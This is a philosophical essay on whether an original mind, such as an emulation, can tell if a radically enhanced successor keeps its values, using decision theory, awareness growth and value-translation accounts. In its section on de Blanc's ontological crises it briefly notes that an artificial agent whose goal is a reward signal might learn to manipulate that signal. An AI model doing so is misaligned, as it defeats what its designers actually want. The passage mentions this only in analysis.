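In a few medical cases, doctors can change a person's state of mind and then change it back. *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), by Leentjens and colleagues, describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease. Surgeons had implanted electrodes in his brain three years earlier to treat the disease, and the electrical stimulation had made him manic. A mood stabiliser did not help. He behaved chaotically, had an inflated sense of his own importance, ran up serious debts and was no longer mentally competent. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his mood returned to normal and he regained his insight and judgement, but his Parkinson's symptoms became far worse. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) add that doctors had less room to adjust the stimulation as the disease progressed.

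Doctors who wanted to know which setting this man preferred would first have to decide at which setting to ask him. There are good reasons to ask when he is lucid. He can then understand the choice, and unlike Mary, he has recently lived in both states. He can also look at evidence that does not depend on his memory or mood, such as what he owes the bank.

This patient would reason best without mania, and that state is presumably also closer to how he was before the stimulation began. But an enhanced successor would reason better than the original, who held the values in question. If we always deferred to the better reasoner, the successor would decide whether it had kept the original's values, even if the enhancement had altered them.

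The patient's doctors could also compare the two states because they understood both well enough to recognise mania. They could see that his debts were a bad sign without being manic themselves. An original might recognise a similar breakdown in its successor, but a successor whose values had changed might manage its money well and show no such sign.

### From ordinary change to enhancement

People who know about these errors can partly correct them. A 30-year-old who expects her values to stay the same can ask some 40-year-olds how theirs changed, then assume that hers will change more than she feels they will. She might also look for signs that her present values are unstable. *Value incoherence precedes value change* reports repeated measurements of the values of 7,126 children and adolescents from seven cultural groups. Values usually form a pattern: people who care a lot about one tend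 to care more about certain others and less about the rest. Young people whose values fitted this pattern poorly at the start tended to change more later. This somewhat supports the idea that conflicts between values lead people to revise them, although children who answered carelessly would also seem both inconsistent and changeable.

Both corrections assume that the person is similar to the people in the studies. The philosopher Sarah Moss shows why this matters with an example retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Suppose half of all people who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who may decline one does not know that her chance is a half, because that figure may be wrong for her group. The general figures would certainly be wrong for the first radically enhanced person's group, and nobody would have figures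 for that group.

The human evidence therefore gives an original reason to distrust its confidence that its values will stay the same, but not a way to estimate how far they will move. The evidence also leaves open whether accurate prediction is possible in principle. The students who failed to foresee how they would change might have done better with more practice or more information about themselves, and an emulation could have far more information than they did. But even if they had predicted every change correctly, they would only have predicted how much they would care about ten values they already understood. The questionnaire had no way to record that someone had come to care about something its designers had not thought of.

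## Choosing when the outcome's value and one's later preferences are unknown

An original that cannot predict how its values will change may still have to decide whether to go ahead with an enhancement. Expected utility theory is economists' and philosophers' standard theory of how to choose under uncertainty. Paul argues that people cannot apply it in the usual way before a transformative experience, but several philosophers have tried to show that they can.

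### The expected-value rule

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, sets out the rule in a form that, slightly simplified, looks like this:

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(a, s)

Here *a* is an option and *s* is one of the ways the world might turn out. P(s | a) is the person's credence, or degree of confidence, that *s* will come about if they choose *a*. U(a, s) is the utility of that outcome, or how much the person values it. The option's expected value, V(a), is the sum (Σ) of each utility multiplied by its probability. According to the theory, the person should choose an option whose expected value is at least as high as any other's.

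Suppose an emulation values its ordinary life at 6. It can accept an enhancement that has a 0.9 chance of working and a 0.1 chance of leaving it with a damaged life, which it values at 0. The expected value of accepting is 0.9 × U(enhanced life) + 0.1 × 0, so the emulation should accept if it values the enhanced life at more than about 6.7.

If the enhancement is epistemically transformative, Paul would say that the emulation cannot fill in this number. Villiger explains that, on her account, people value a possible future by mentally simulating what it would be like, and they can do this only if they have had that kind of experience before. The emulation may know other things about the enhanced life, such as how much it would earn, but what it cannot imagine might be good or bad enough to outweigh them all.

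A personally transformative enhancement causes a different problem. The formula has only one U, so every outcome must be valued by a single set of preferences. If the enhancement changes what the emulation cares about, there are at least two sets, and the formula includes no rule for choosing between them.

Paul's challenge concerns how people reason as well as what they choose. Pettigrew imagines someone who takes an umbrella because he always dresses as much like Mary Poppins as possible. If it is likely to rain and he hates getting wet, he has made the choice with the highest expected value, but for a silly reason. Similarly, an emulation that tossed a coin might happen to make the better choice, but Paul asks whether it could work out which choice was better.

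It also matters whether the missing utility is unknown or does not exist. In the talk *The Transformative Experience*, Paul said that for someone who has never eaten durian, the utility of its taste is in a certain sense "not defined". Pettigrew doubts that her examples support this. If utility measured pleasure, for example, there could already be a fact about how much this person would enjoy durian, even if nobody could know it yet, and decision theory has ways of dealing with unknown facts.

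### Estimating a value without imagining it

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argue that people can estimate how valuable an experience would be without knowing what it is like. In their main example, a funfair has a free attraction called the Mystery Closet, which gives customers a very rare experience. Thousands have tried it, and all of them say they greatly valued it. Mary, the scientist from the black-and-white room, has no idea what happens in the closet, but she has excellent evidence that she would be glad she went in. Other writers retell the example with a mystery box.

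If people could never value an experience they had not had, decision theory would fail for almost every choice. Dougherty and colleagues point out that accepting a first date brings a small chance of becoming a parent. People who could put no value on parenthood could not calculate whether to go.

Dougherty and colleagues also distinguish not knowing what an experience is like from not knowing which experience one will have. A commuter under a grey sky does not know whether she will walk home wet or dry, but she knows what both are like. Nobody knows what it is like for a bat to find an insect by echolocation, although it may feel only one way. Decision theory was designed for the commuter's kind of uncertainty. Dougherty and colleagues suggest that Mary seems unable to value seeing red mainly because she has this kind of uncertainty too, since red might either frighten or delight her.

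Behaviour can also provide evidence of enjoyment. Anyone who watches a dog chase a seagull and wag its tail can tell that it is enjoying itself, without knowing what it is like to be a dog. An enhanced successor's behaviour might be harder to interpret, because people have had thousands of years to learn how dogs show pleasure but no comparable experience with such a successor.

Dougherty and colleagues report that Paul agreed people could rationally rely on testimony about the Mystery Closet, where all the customers say the same thing. But she thinks the difficulty remains for major decisions on which reports conflict, as they do for parenthood. Dougherty and colleagues accept that such decisions are hard, but they attribute the difficulty to poor evidence, which also makes many familiar choices hard.

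Pettigrew shows how to include conflicting reports in the calculation. He proposes that people treat their own later valuation as uncertain, as they already treat the weather. The emulation would divide "the enhancement works" into several outcomes, such as one in which the emulation values the result highly and another in which it dislikes the result. Each outcome's description includes its utility, so the emulation needs only to judge how likely each outcome is.

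Suppose 1,000 similar emulations have already accepted the enhancement, and it damaged 100 of them. Of the rest, 600 value their new lives at 10 and 300 value theirs at −5. If our emulation adopts these proportions as its credences, the expected value of accepting is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5. This is less than the 6 it already has, so it should refuse.

### Whether the reports apply

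Sarah Moss would object that the emulation may not belong with the other 1,000. Her example of childbirth shows how general figures can mislead an individual. According to Pettigrew, she holds that a probability gives someone a reason to act only if they know it, which requires being able to rule out that a different figure applies to them. She accepts general figures when little is at stake, as in choosing between Marmite and Vegemite, but not for deciding whether to have a child.

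Suppose, for example, that the emulation has spent its life doing mathematics, and that mathematicians respond to enhancement unusually well. Perhaps 80 per cent of them would value the result at 10 and 10 per cent at −5, while 10 per cent would suffer damage. The expected value of accepting would then be 7.5, so the emulation should accept.

Pettigrew replies that people can include their uncertainty about which figures apply, without having to rule out every other group. If the emulation is 70 per cent confident in the mathematicians' figures and 30 per cent confident in the general ones, the expected value is 0.7 × 7.5 + 0.3 × 4.5 = 6.6, and it should accept by a small margin. He adds that Moss's worry also applies to choices that don't involve transformative experiences. For example, a doctor whose treatment cured 98 per cent of patients in a trial cannot be certain that her own patient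 resembles them.

This reply is convincing when the person has some evidence about which figures apply, as the doctor usually does. Pettigrew himself thinks that a person whose credences are unjustified is not fully rational, even if they calculate correctly. The first emulation to undergo a radical enhancement would have little reason to be 70 per cent rather than 20 per cent confident in any figures. It could still calculate an answer from guessed numbers, but a slightly different guess might reverse that answer.

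### Authenticity and discovery

Paul objects to choosing by other people's reports alone, even when the reports are good. In *Becoming a Vampire*, she says that people should consider what friends and scientists tell them but weigh it from their own point of view. She thinks that someone who relies only on how people in general respond decides impersonally. In a passage that Pettigrew quotes, she warns of "a future determined by Big Data or Big Morality". She calls choices made in this way inauthentic. According to Villiger, her view implies that even someone who miraculously knew an outcome's exact value could not choose it authentically without imagining it.

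Paul gives the example of Anne, who has always expected that having a child would make her miserable. Anne learns from research that parenthood would maximise her utility, so she decides to have a child. Paul finds this bizarre, but Dougherty and colleagues think Anne has simply learned something about what would satisfy her. They suspect that Paul has confused two ways in which a choice can be a person's own: it can depend on imagining what the outcome would be like for them, or it can aim to satisfy their own desires. They see a link between authenticity and a person's own desires, but not between authenticity and imagination, and people can learn from testimony what would satisfy their desires.

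Pettigrew agrees. He argues that someone who uses statistics to predict their own reactions is still trying to find out what they themselves would value, whereas someone who settles a moral question by copying the majority has let others' values replace their own.

This seems right about evidence, although Paul may have identified something that people want from their biggest decisions. Most of us would feel uneasy if a friend decided to marry based on a survey, even a very good one. But authenticity matters less to an original that only wants to know what its successor cares about. A true answer would be equally useful whether it came from statistics or from imagining the successor's life.

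Paul's own solution is to choose for the sake of discovery. The traveller choosing breakfast in Thailand can ask whether they want to find out what durian tastes like. Someone facing a transformative experience can likewise ask whether they want to discover who they will become. Since they can know now how much they want that discovery, neither kind of transformation prevents them from choosing.

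Pettigrew objects to this proposal because discovering the taste of durian and eating durian for the first time are the same event, so the taste is still unknown under the new description. Paul avoids the problem only by ignoring every reason except the desire for discovery, which Pettigrew thinks is no more justified than ignoring everything except, say, the beauty of the outcome. Villiger adds that if an unknown experience could be bad enough to outweigh all the other reasons, it could also outweigh the value of discovery. The proposal also gives little help in choosing between two transformative experiences, and Callard objects that Paul provides no way to value one discovery above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions the worry that someone who has a child in order to discover who they will become may be neglecting the child.

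A strong desire for discovery would also give an original no information about its successor's values. It would have the same reason to accept a successor devoted to the original's friends as one indifferent to them.

### Adding up present and later selves

The calculation based on reports from 1,000 emulations used figures of 10 and −5, which came from emulations that had already changed. If the enhancement altered their preferences, those figures measure how well the new life suits preferences our emulation does not yet have.

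People who always choose by their present preferences might pay for something they won't enjoy when they get it, even if this way of choosing seems simplest. Pettigrew gives the example of Erik, whose pension scheme offers him a trip to a theme park full of frightening rides when he is 90 if he pays an extra £50 this month. Erik would love the trip today, so he might pay if he went by his present tastes alone, but he will probably not enjoy it at 90.

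Relying only on later preferences can also go wrong, because a person may come to prefer whichever option she did not choose. Cheragh has been planning a novel for five years. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise, she will find the book disappointing, and she will wish she had not bothered. If she does not write it, her standards will stay the same, and she will know the book would have met them and wish she had written it.

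Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, deals with such cases by counting only how a person feels about a life while actually leading it. How they would have felt about a life they never led is irrelevant. Pettigrew instead gives every self some say. He treats the choice like one made by a group whose members want different things, and takes a weighted average of their utilities:

U(s) = α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s)

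Each U on the right is the utility that one past, present or future self assigns to the outcome, and each α is that self's weight. The weights add up to 1. The person uses the resulting average as the outcome's utility in the expected-value rule. They use only their present credences, because Pettigrew thinks a rational person's present beliefs already take account of what they know about their later beliefs. Their present desires do not take account of their later desires in this way.

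In an invented example with one present self and one later self, the present self values the enhanced life at 2 and the ordinary life at 6. With the enhancement, the later self will value the enhanced life at 9. Without it, the later self will still value the ordinary life at 6. To keep the sums short, suppose all of this is certain.

| | Enhanced life | Ordinary life |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the present self | 2 | 6 |
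| Value to the later self | 9 | 6 |
| Total with weights of 0.6 (present) and 0.4 (later) | 4.8 | 6 |
| Total with weights of 0.3 (present) and 0.7 (later) | 6.9 | 6 |

The original should refuse with the first pair of weights and accept with the second. The two options tie when the present self has a weight of 3/7, or about 0.43. Pettigrew's own example works the same way. Aneri could become a police officer, which she now values at 3 but would come to value at 10, or a conservation officer, which she would always value at 5. She should join the police only if her present self's weight is below 5/7. On Bykvist's view, the 2 in the table would presumably not count, because the present self is not leading the enhanced life, which would leave 9 for accepting and 6 for refusing.

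So the choice depends on the weights, and it is hard to say what they should be. If every year of life counted equally, a successor that lived for a thousand years would almost completely outweigh the present self. Pettigrew mentions that people might give more weight to selves that are closer in time or more similar to them. Similarity seems a natural choice, since many people would want a self with very different values to have less say. But the original would have to know how similar its successor's values were to its own before it could start the calculation.

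### How finely to describe the outcomes

Weighted averages are also odd in that their recommendation can depend on what is averaged. Pettigrew illustrates this with Maura and Noni, who are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington*. Both value staying at home at 0. Maura would value a film about the president at 3 and a political drama set in the city at −5, and Noni's values are the other way round. Each is 75 per cent confident that *Washington* is the kind of film they would like. Going to the cinema is worth 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × (−5) = 1 to each of them, so if they average these expected values, they should go. But if they first average how much they would value each film, they get (3 − 5) ÷ 2 = −1 for either film, so they should stay at home.

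The same thing can happen when Pettigrew averages across one person's selves. In his example, someone should adopt a child if "becoming her parent" counts as one outcome, but not if it is split into "she is an introvert" and "she is an extrovert". His solution is to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of the person's past, present or possible future selves cares about.

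Someone deciding whether to adopt would have to list everything their later self might care about, which is a lot of work but perhaps possible. A person considering radical enhancement would face the same task, but may be unable to describe some of the things their enhanced successor might care about.

### Putting two selves on one scale

The table also assumes that the successor's 9 and the original's 6 are on the same scale. Utilities, like temperatures, can be recorded on different scales. Doubling all of a person's utilities and adding 1 changes the numbers but not the person's preferences. This doesn't matter when only one self is involved. But averaging two selves' utilities may be the same mistake as averaging Celsius readings with Fahrenheit readings.

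Halving every number the successor assigns would leave its choices unchanged but lower the value it places on its life from 9 to 4.5. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the total for the enhanced life would fall from 6.9 to 3.75, and the original should refuse the enhancement. We cannot tell from the successor's preferences alone whether 9 or 4.5 is right.

Pettigrew argues that strength of desire is psychologically real and that the risks people take reveal it. He quotes the economist John Harsanyi, who said that if a person risked his life to get a university education, he must value it very highly. To measure a desire more exactly, we can offer a person a choice between a given outcome and a gamble between the best and worst possible outcomes, then find the lowest chance of the best at which they would take the gamble. But this only places the outcome between that person's own best and worst,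 and does not show whether one person's best is better than another's. Risks could also mislead us about a successor that kept backups of itself, because it might take a chance that would terrify its original even if it wanted the prize no more than the original did.

Pettigrew proposes a method he calls matching intervals for putting selves on a common scale. Roughly, one finds a difference between two outcomes that matters as much to one self as some difference matters to another, and uses that match to adjust their scales. For instance, if a woman at 30 minds losing a friend exactly as much as she will at 60, this could help link her two scales. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes it as an open question whether any such comparison succeeds, and mentions that research on how disabled people judge their own welfare suggests the comparisons are difficult.

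Even if matching works well for ordinary lives, an original would need to find something that matters as much to its successor as some other thing matters to the original. It could not assume that losing a friend would matter equally to both, because the successor may care less about friends. It would already have to know a good deal about the successor's values to find a reliable match.

### Future selves as other people

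According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Paul made a different objection in 2022, arguing that Pettigrew's theory treats a person's future self as a third party rather than as an integrated part of the same self. Pettigrew accepts the comparison of a person to a group. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he says that in such situations he should treat himself as "a corporate entity, a collective", made up of selves with different values.

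Paul's complaint is somewhat persuasive when a person is deciding whether to have a child. That person wants to know whether the life will be good for her, and it may not reassure her that someone with her name but different values will enjoy it. The complaint is less persuasive when the original and the successor exist at the same time, because the successor is then someone else. But in that case it is less clear why the original should count the successor's satisfaction when working out what is good for itself. It might do so out of kindness, as it might for a friend, but Pettigrew's theory is about how to choose for one's own changing selves.

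Some people would rather give a future self's values no weight. Parfit's young Russian socialist, for example, disowns in advance the rich man he may become. In Pettigrew's terms, he gives that man a weight of zero, so the rich man's enjoyment of his estates, however great, would add nothing to the total. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that Chan makes a similar point about Pascal's wager, the argument for believing in God for the sake of infinite happiness. Chan argues that if faith would turn an unbeliever into a different person, the believer's happiness would not benefit the unbeliever.

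In a less dramatic case from Pettigrew, Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity after he retires. He wants to sign, but he knows that once he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. Signing would prevent his later self from acting on its own values. An original might similarly want to restrict its successor, for example by putting its savings out of the successor's reach.

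Whether this is wise depends on what the later self will be like. The young Russian knows which ideals he is afraid of losing and roughly what a man without them would do with his money. Fernando knows that his older self will be thinking of his children, and he might even sympathise. An original that knew much less about its successor's values could disown a successor that kept all its ideals but pursued them in ways it did not recognise, or give a large weight to one that had abandoned them.

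The weighted total would not reveal the mistake, because a utility measures how much someone values a life, not why. Suppose the original in the table cares most about relieving animal suffering. Its successor might value its own life at 9 because it has found ways to relieve far more suffering than the original could, or because it has stopped caring about animals and spends its time composing music. If the original cannot tell which will happen, it may value the prospect at 2 in both cases, and with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 the total will be 6.9 either way. It could then rationally accept the enhancement without knowing whether its successor would still care about animals.

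## Values about things the original has no concept for

An original that doesn't know whether its successor will care about animals or about music still understands both, so it can list the two possibilities and give each a probability. But a far more intelligent successor might care most about something the original could not think of, and the original could not include that in its list.

### Incomplete lists

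In *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, Steele and Stefánsson describe someone deciding whether to go to a cinema that shows one foreign film each evening. She thinks tonight's film will be either French or German, and either a thriller or a comedy. She can give each of these four possibilities a probability and revise it if she sees a poster. Then it occurs to her that the film could be a drama. She still knows no more about which of the four is true, but she has found out that her list was incomplete.

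Philosophers and economists call this awareness growth. Adding dramas to the list is an expansion, because a drama is neither a thriller nor a comedy. The cinema-goer might instead realise that her enjoyment will depend on how difficult the language is. This would be a refinement, because it splits each of her four possibilities into an easy version and a difficult one.

In a later paper, *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning* (2022), Steele and Stefánsson argue that Paul's epistemically transformative experiences are cases of awareness growth. Someone about to become a parent does not know what the possible experiences are, let alone which she will have. She might discover a kind of tiredness that still lets her function fairly well, or find that her enjoyment of other people's company now depends on how sociable her child is. Dougherty and colleagues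 had traced much of Mary's difficulty to ordinary uncertainty about whether red would delight or frighten her. Steele and Stefánsson think such uncertainty is too common to explain what is unusual about these cases. They accept that awareness can also grow in ways unrelated to what an experience feels like, which makes their account useful for an original that lacks its successor's abilities as well as its experiences.

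However, the cinema-goer already knew what a drama was and had not thought of it, whereas the original may lack the concept altogether. Most examples of awareness growth are like the cinema-goer's, so what is true of them may not be true of the original.

### Keeping the old ratios

The standard Bayesian rule for learning applies when someone finds out that a possibility on their list is true. They drop whatever this rules out and scale up the rest, so that the remaining possibilities keep their relative probabilities. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a similar rule for additions to the list. The new possibility takes some probability from the old ones, but the ratios between the old ones stay fixed:

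P₊(A) / P₊(B) = P(A) / P(B)

A and B are two possibilities from the original list that cannot both be true, and each started with a probability above zero. P is the person's credence before the list grew, and P₊ is their credence afterwards.

Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, illustrates the rule with a weather forecast example from the philosopher Richard Bradley. Someone gives a probability of 0.4 to cold rain, 0.1 to snow in the cold, and 0.5 to other kinds of weather. Then they realise that it might be misty. If they give mist a probability of 0.2, everything else must share the remaining 0.8. Cold rain falls to 0.32 and snow in the cold to 0.08, so rain is still four times as likely as snow. Under the rule, they could also give mist 0.5, which would leave 0.2 for the rain and 0.05 for the snow. The rule therefore does not fully determine the new probabilities,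 as Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) point out in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*.

The rule seems reasonable for mist, but a new possibility can also be evidence about the old ones. In another of Steele and Stefánsson's examples, a man sees his partner go into his best friend's house on an evening when she said she had to work. He concludes that they are having an affair. Suppose he thinks this four times as likely as their being just good friends. Someone then suggests that the two might be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which had not crossed his mind. Under reverse Bayesianism, he should still think an affair four times as likely as friendship, but the suggestion gives him a good reason to change that ratio.

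In one of Mahtani's two counterexamples, a guest is staying with Bob, who rents a room from a landlord who lives in the same flat. The guest hears singing in the shower and thinks the singer is equally likely to be the landlord or Bob, at 0.5 each. Since Bob is the only tenant the guest has thought of, the probability that a tenant is singing is also 0.5. The guest then realizes there may be another tenant. The guest should still think the landlord and Bob equally likely, perhaps at 0.4 each with 0.2 for the other tenant, which would raise the probability that a tenant is singing to 0.6.

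In the other, someone is about to see a fair ten-pence coin tossed and believes that the tails side always shows a lion. They give heads, tails and the lion a probability of 0.5 each. They then become aware that some of these coins show Stonehenge instead. This time tails should stay at 0.5, and only the lion should lose probability. The two people began with the same pattern of probabilities, but one should keep the ratio between the landlord and Bob, and the other the ratio between heads and tails, so no rule based only on the earlier probabilities can give both answers.

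Defenders of the rule have tried to repair it. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, generalised it so that a discovery can rule out some old possibilities. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, splits awareness growth into two stages, in which people first revise what they are aware of and then extend their beliefs to it. He argues from Mahtani's cases that we need a theory of the first stage before we can state a rule for the second.

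Mahtani's own explanation is that people have attitudes towards possibilities they have never consciously considered. For example, a first-time guest in what looks like a shared flat would be only mildly surprised to meet another tenant, while a close friend who had often stayed there would be astonished. Both have these dispositions before they think of another tenant, and the dispositions help to explain how each should respond. But Mahtani sets aside radically new concepts and transformative experiences, where people may have no such attitudes. An original trying to anticipate its successor's concerns may be in this position.

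### Making room for "something else"

People who suspect that their list is incomplete can add a catch-all entry for everything they have not thought of. The forecaster could have given "some other weather" a probability of 0.2 from the start and moved that probability to mist later.

Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a catch-all always makes sense to the person using it. They argue that to understand "everything that is not on my list", a person would need some grasp of everything, including what they cannot yet describe. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson defends catch-alls and sees awareness growth as becoming better able to tell possibilities apart. On her view, the forecaster who thinks of mist has divided up a possibility that was already there. Even if she is right, the original could assign a probability of 0.9 to "my successor cares about something I cannot conceive of"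 and still know nothing about what that something is.

A decision also requires a value for the catch-all. In their 2022 paper, Steele and Stefánsson suggest that people average the values they might place on it once they are more aware, weighted by probability. Someone who sees a 0.7 chance of valuing the catch-all at 8 and a 0.3 chance of valuing it at −2 should value it now at 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × (−2) = 5. They could base these estimates on how surprises have turned out in similar decisions, such as earlier changes of career.

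But this advice applies only to later selves that have become more aware without otherwise changing for the worse. An original would have to distinguish futures in which enhancement only made it more aware from those in which enhancement also corrupted its values. It may be able to assign a probability to each kind of future, but this would not tell it which kind of successor it had.

### A matching rule for values

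Karni and Vierø's 2013 model also assumes that people keep ranking lotteries the same way when new courses of action become available. This suggests that we could define shared values as agreement on familiar options: a successor shares the original's values if it ranks every option the original understands, and every gamble between such options, as the original does. Including gambles means that the two must also agree on how much better one option is than another. The original could apply this test without understanding anything new. It could write a questionnaire, fill it in before the enhancement and compare the successor's answers with its own.

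The first problem is that a new concept may reveal a difference between options that once looked alike. Suppose a man who has no concept of plagiarism is judging a poetry competition and thinks two of the poems are equally good. He knows that one entrant copied hers out of an old book, but he doesn't think this matters. After someone explains plagiarism to him, he prefers the other poem. According to the matching rule, his values have changed, although he might say that he has always cared about honesty and fairness and had failed to see that they applied.

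Exempting any option that a new concept has split may not save the rule, because, as Steele and Stefánsson observe, awareness growth can change how people understand all their old possibilities. If a successor saw new distinctions everywhere, there might be very few options left to compare, and the original could not tell which ones they were. We could instead ask whether the original would have changed its ranking in the same way if it had acquired the concept. That may be a better definition, but the original could not test for it with a questionnaire.

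The matching rule can also accept a successor that it ought to reject. Reverse Bayesianism leaves open how much probability a new possibility should get, and the matching rule likewise leaves open how much value a new option should get. Imagine two possible successors, A and B, with these values:

| | Original | Successor A | Successor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curing a friend's illness | 10 | 10 | 10 |
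| Going to a concert | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Staying at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New option 1 | no concept of it | 9 | −9 |
| New option 2 | no concept of it | −9 | 9 |

Both successors pass the test. For example, both are indifferent between a concert and a 40 per cent chance of curing the friend. The original could ask them a million questions about illness, concerts and gambles between them, and both would give the same answers. Yet A would devote itself to something that B would go to great lengths to prevent. Even if we added any number of new options to the table and made A and B disagree about all of them, no test that asks them to rank options the original understands could tell them apart.

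The original has one way to ask about what it cannot conceive of, a catch-all question such as "Would you let my friend die for the sake of anything I don't understand?" If A would and B would not, honest answers would distinguish them. But A and B might both refuse to let the friend die. They might give the same answer to every such question, because both protect everything the original understands and disagree only about the rest.

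Some originals would be satisfied with either. Others would want to know more, because the values they can't yet assess could matter a great deal. A five-year-old can see that her father keeps his promises and is kind to the dog, but she can't ask whether he launders money. If he does, she may feel when she is older that he never had the values she thought they shared. New option 1 might be as bad as anything the original already condemns, but in a way the original has no concept for. The original might still learn something from other evidence, such as how A and B came to be as they are.

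### Translating a goal into a new model of the world

To show that A, say, was the true heir, we would need a principle for extending old values to new options. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, proposed one for artificial agents. He imagines an agent that models the world using classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers have defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. It has no reason to give up its goal, but the goal no longer refers to anything in its model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an "ontology" is the agent's model of what exists.

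Giving the agent a goal about its own inputs, such as a reward signal, could avoid the crisis because the possible inputs stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this because the signal is only a proxy for what the programmers care about, and the agent might learn to manipulate it.

He instead translates the goal. A map, φ, takes each state of the new model to a state of the old one, or to several old states with different probabilities. The agent then values a new state at whatever it would have expected from the corresponding old states:

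U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) × U_old(o)

In this formula, *s* is a state of the new model, each *o* is a state of the old one, and φ(o | s) is the probability that the map takes *s* to *o*.

To find φ, de Blanc looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let each model simulate the other as well as possible. Suppose we translate a state from the new model into the old one, work out where an action would lead, and translate the result back. If the maps are good, the result will be close to what the new model predicts directly. The maps should also preserve what the agent would see in each state. De Blanc measures the errors with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and uses a program to search for the maps that minimize the total error.

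He tried this on a small example. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four places, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The program found several candidate translations, and the best after ten runs matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one. The new second place matched the old second, the new fourth matched the old third, and the new middle place was split about equally between the old second and third. The agent should therefore still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect.

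If the agent's goal had been to stand in the second of the four places, however, the same map would give the new second place a value of 1 and the middle place about 0.5. It isn't obvious that the agent should be half satisfied with the middle place. The map reflects how the two corridors work, which may not settle what the agent cared about in the first one.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for a certain class of models and would take far too much computation for large ones. A more important limitation for an original is that every new value is an average of old values, so nothing in the new model can be better than the best state in the old one or worse than the worst. An agent that translated its goals this way could never discover a good greater than any it had known. The method would select a successor, but perhaps only by excluding this possibility, which is one reason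 people want to become more intelligent.

The original would also find it hard to check the translation. We can see that de Blanc's program did well because we understand both corridors, but the original would understand only its own model. It would be like someone who speaks only English checking an English–Japanese dictionary.

### Valuing what one cannot yet conceive

Nick Bostrom thinks people may already value things that only an enhanced mind could appreciate. In *Transhumanist Values* (2003), he suggests that we may lack the brainpower to form a realistic idea of what "posthumans", or radically enhanced humans, would care about, much as chimpanzees cannot understand human ambitions. He does not claim that posthuman concepts would be logically beyond us.

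Bostrom argues that people can pursue posthuman values without abandoning their own. He relies on a theory from David Lewis. As Bostrom states it, your values are exactly the things you would want to want if you were perfectly acquainted with them and thought about them as clearly as possible. "Want to want" excludes cravings that a person would rather not have. Something can be one of your values now even if you have never encountered it or cannot think clearly enough about it. This is because you are already disposed to want to want it under those conditions, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it.

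If this is right, there may be a fact about whether A or B shares the original's values, even though they agree on every option the original understands. If the original would want to want new option 1 when fully acquainted with both new options and thinking clearly, then A has kept the original's values and B has not. The theory can also accommodate the poetry judge, who would have cared about plagiarism all along if he had understood it. Unlike de Blanc's translation, the theory allows for something better than anything the original has known.

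The result of this test depends on which conditions count as ideal, one of the questions that Lewis (1989) says his definition raises in *Dispositional theories of value*. If "as clearly as possible" means as clearly as the original's present mind could manage at its best, many posthuman values will fail the test, because that mind could never grasp them. If it means as clearly as any mind could think, the original may need so much alteration that we could learn little about its present dispositions from its later responses, just as we couldn't learn whether a glass is fragile by turning it into a different material and then dropping it.

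Acquaintance raises a similar difficulty. In Paul's example, a human might have to become a vampire to be perfectly acquainted with a vampire's life. Afterwards they would probably want to want that life. This could show that they had valued such a life all along, or only that the bite makes people value it. Bostrom's argument requires that they had valued it all along, so we need some way to exclude changes that create a value instead of revealing one.

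The result might also depend on the order of the changes. Suppose that engineers could improve an emulation's understanding of other minds first and its mathematics second, or the other way round. The resulting minds might be equally clear-headed and equally well acquainted with everything, but what each learned to care about early on could affect what it noticed later, so one procedure might produce A and the other B. If a want counts when either procedure would produce it, the original already values both new options, even though A thinks one is terrible and B thinks the other is. If both procedures must produce the want, the original values neither. Bostrom says only that some posthuman values may already be ours, which could be true even if very few are.

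Even if philosophers agreed on the ideal conditions, the original could hardly know that its successor had met them. It could sometimes tell that the successor had not, for instance if the successor had overlooked something the original knew or had made a simple mistake in reasoning. But to confirm that the successor was perfectly acquainted with the options, the original would need to know that nothing was missing from a list it mostly could not understand. The successor might not know either, since it could have a catch-all of its own. The successor might report that new option 1 was what the original had really wanted all along, but a successor whose enhancement had created that desire might report the same thing.

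## What the successor's approval of the change shows

If asked afterwards, a radically enhanced successor would very probably say it was glad of the enhancement. But a successor that had lost the original's values might be just as glad, so the original needs to judge how much weight to give this answer.

### Agar's body snatchers

In the 1956 film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, alien seed pods take over the people of a small Californian town while they sleep. Afterwards the townspeople look the same and remember everything, but they no longer feel love, ambition, desire or faith. They do not miss these feelings, and they find life simpler without heartbreak and failure. They cooperate easily and urge the few remaining humans to join them. The town's doctor has seen what happened to his neighbours and fights to stay awake so that he is not taken over too.

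Agar uses the film to introduce what he calls a transformative change. *Review of “Truly Human Enhancement”* (McBain, 2014) describes this as a change in someone's mental or physical characteristics that causes and justifies a significant shift in how they evaluate many of their own experiences, beliefs or achievements. Unlike Paul's "transformative experience", it need not teach the person anything new.

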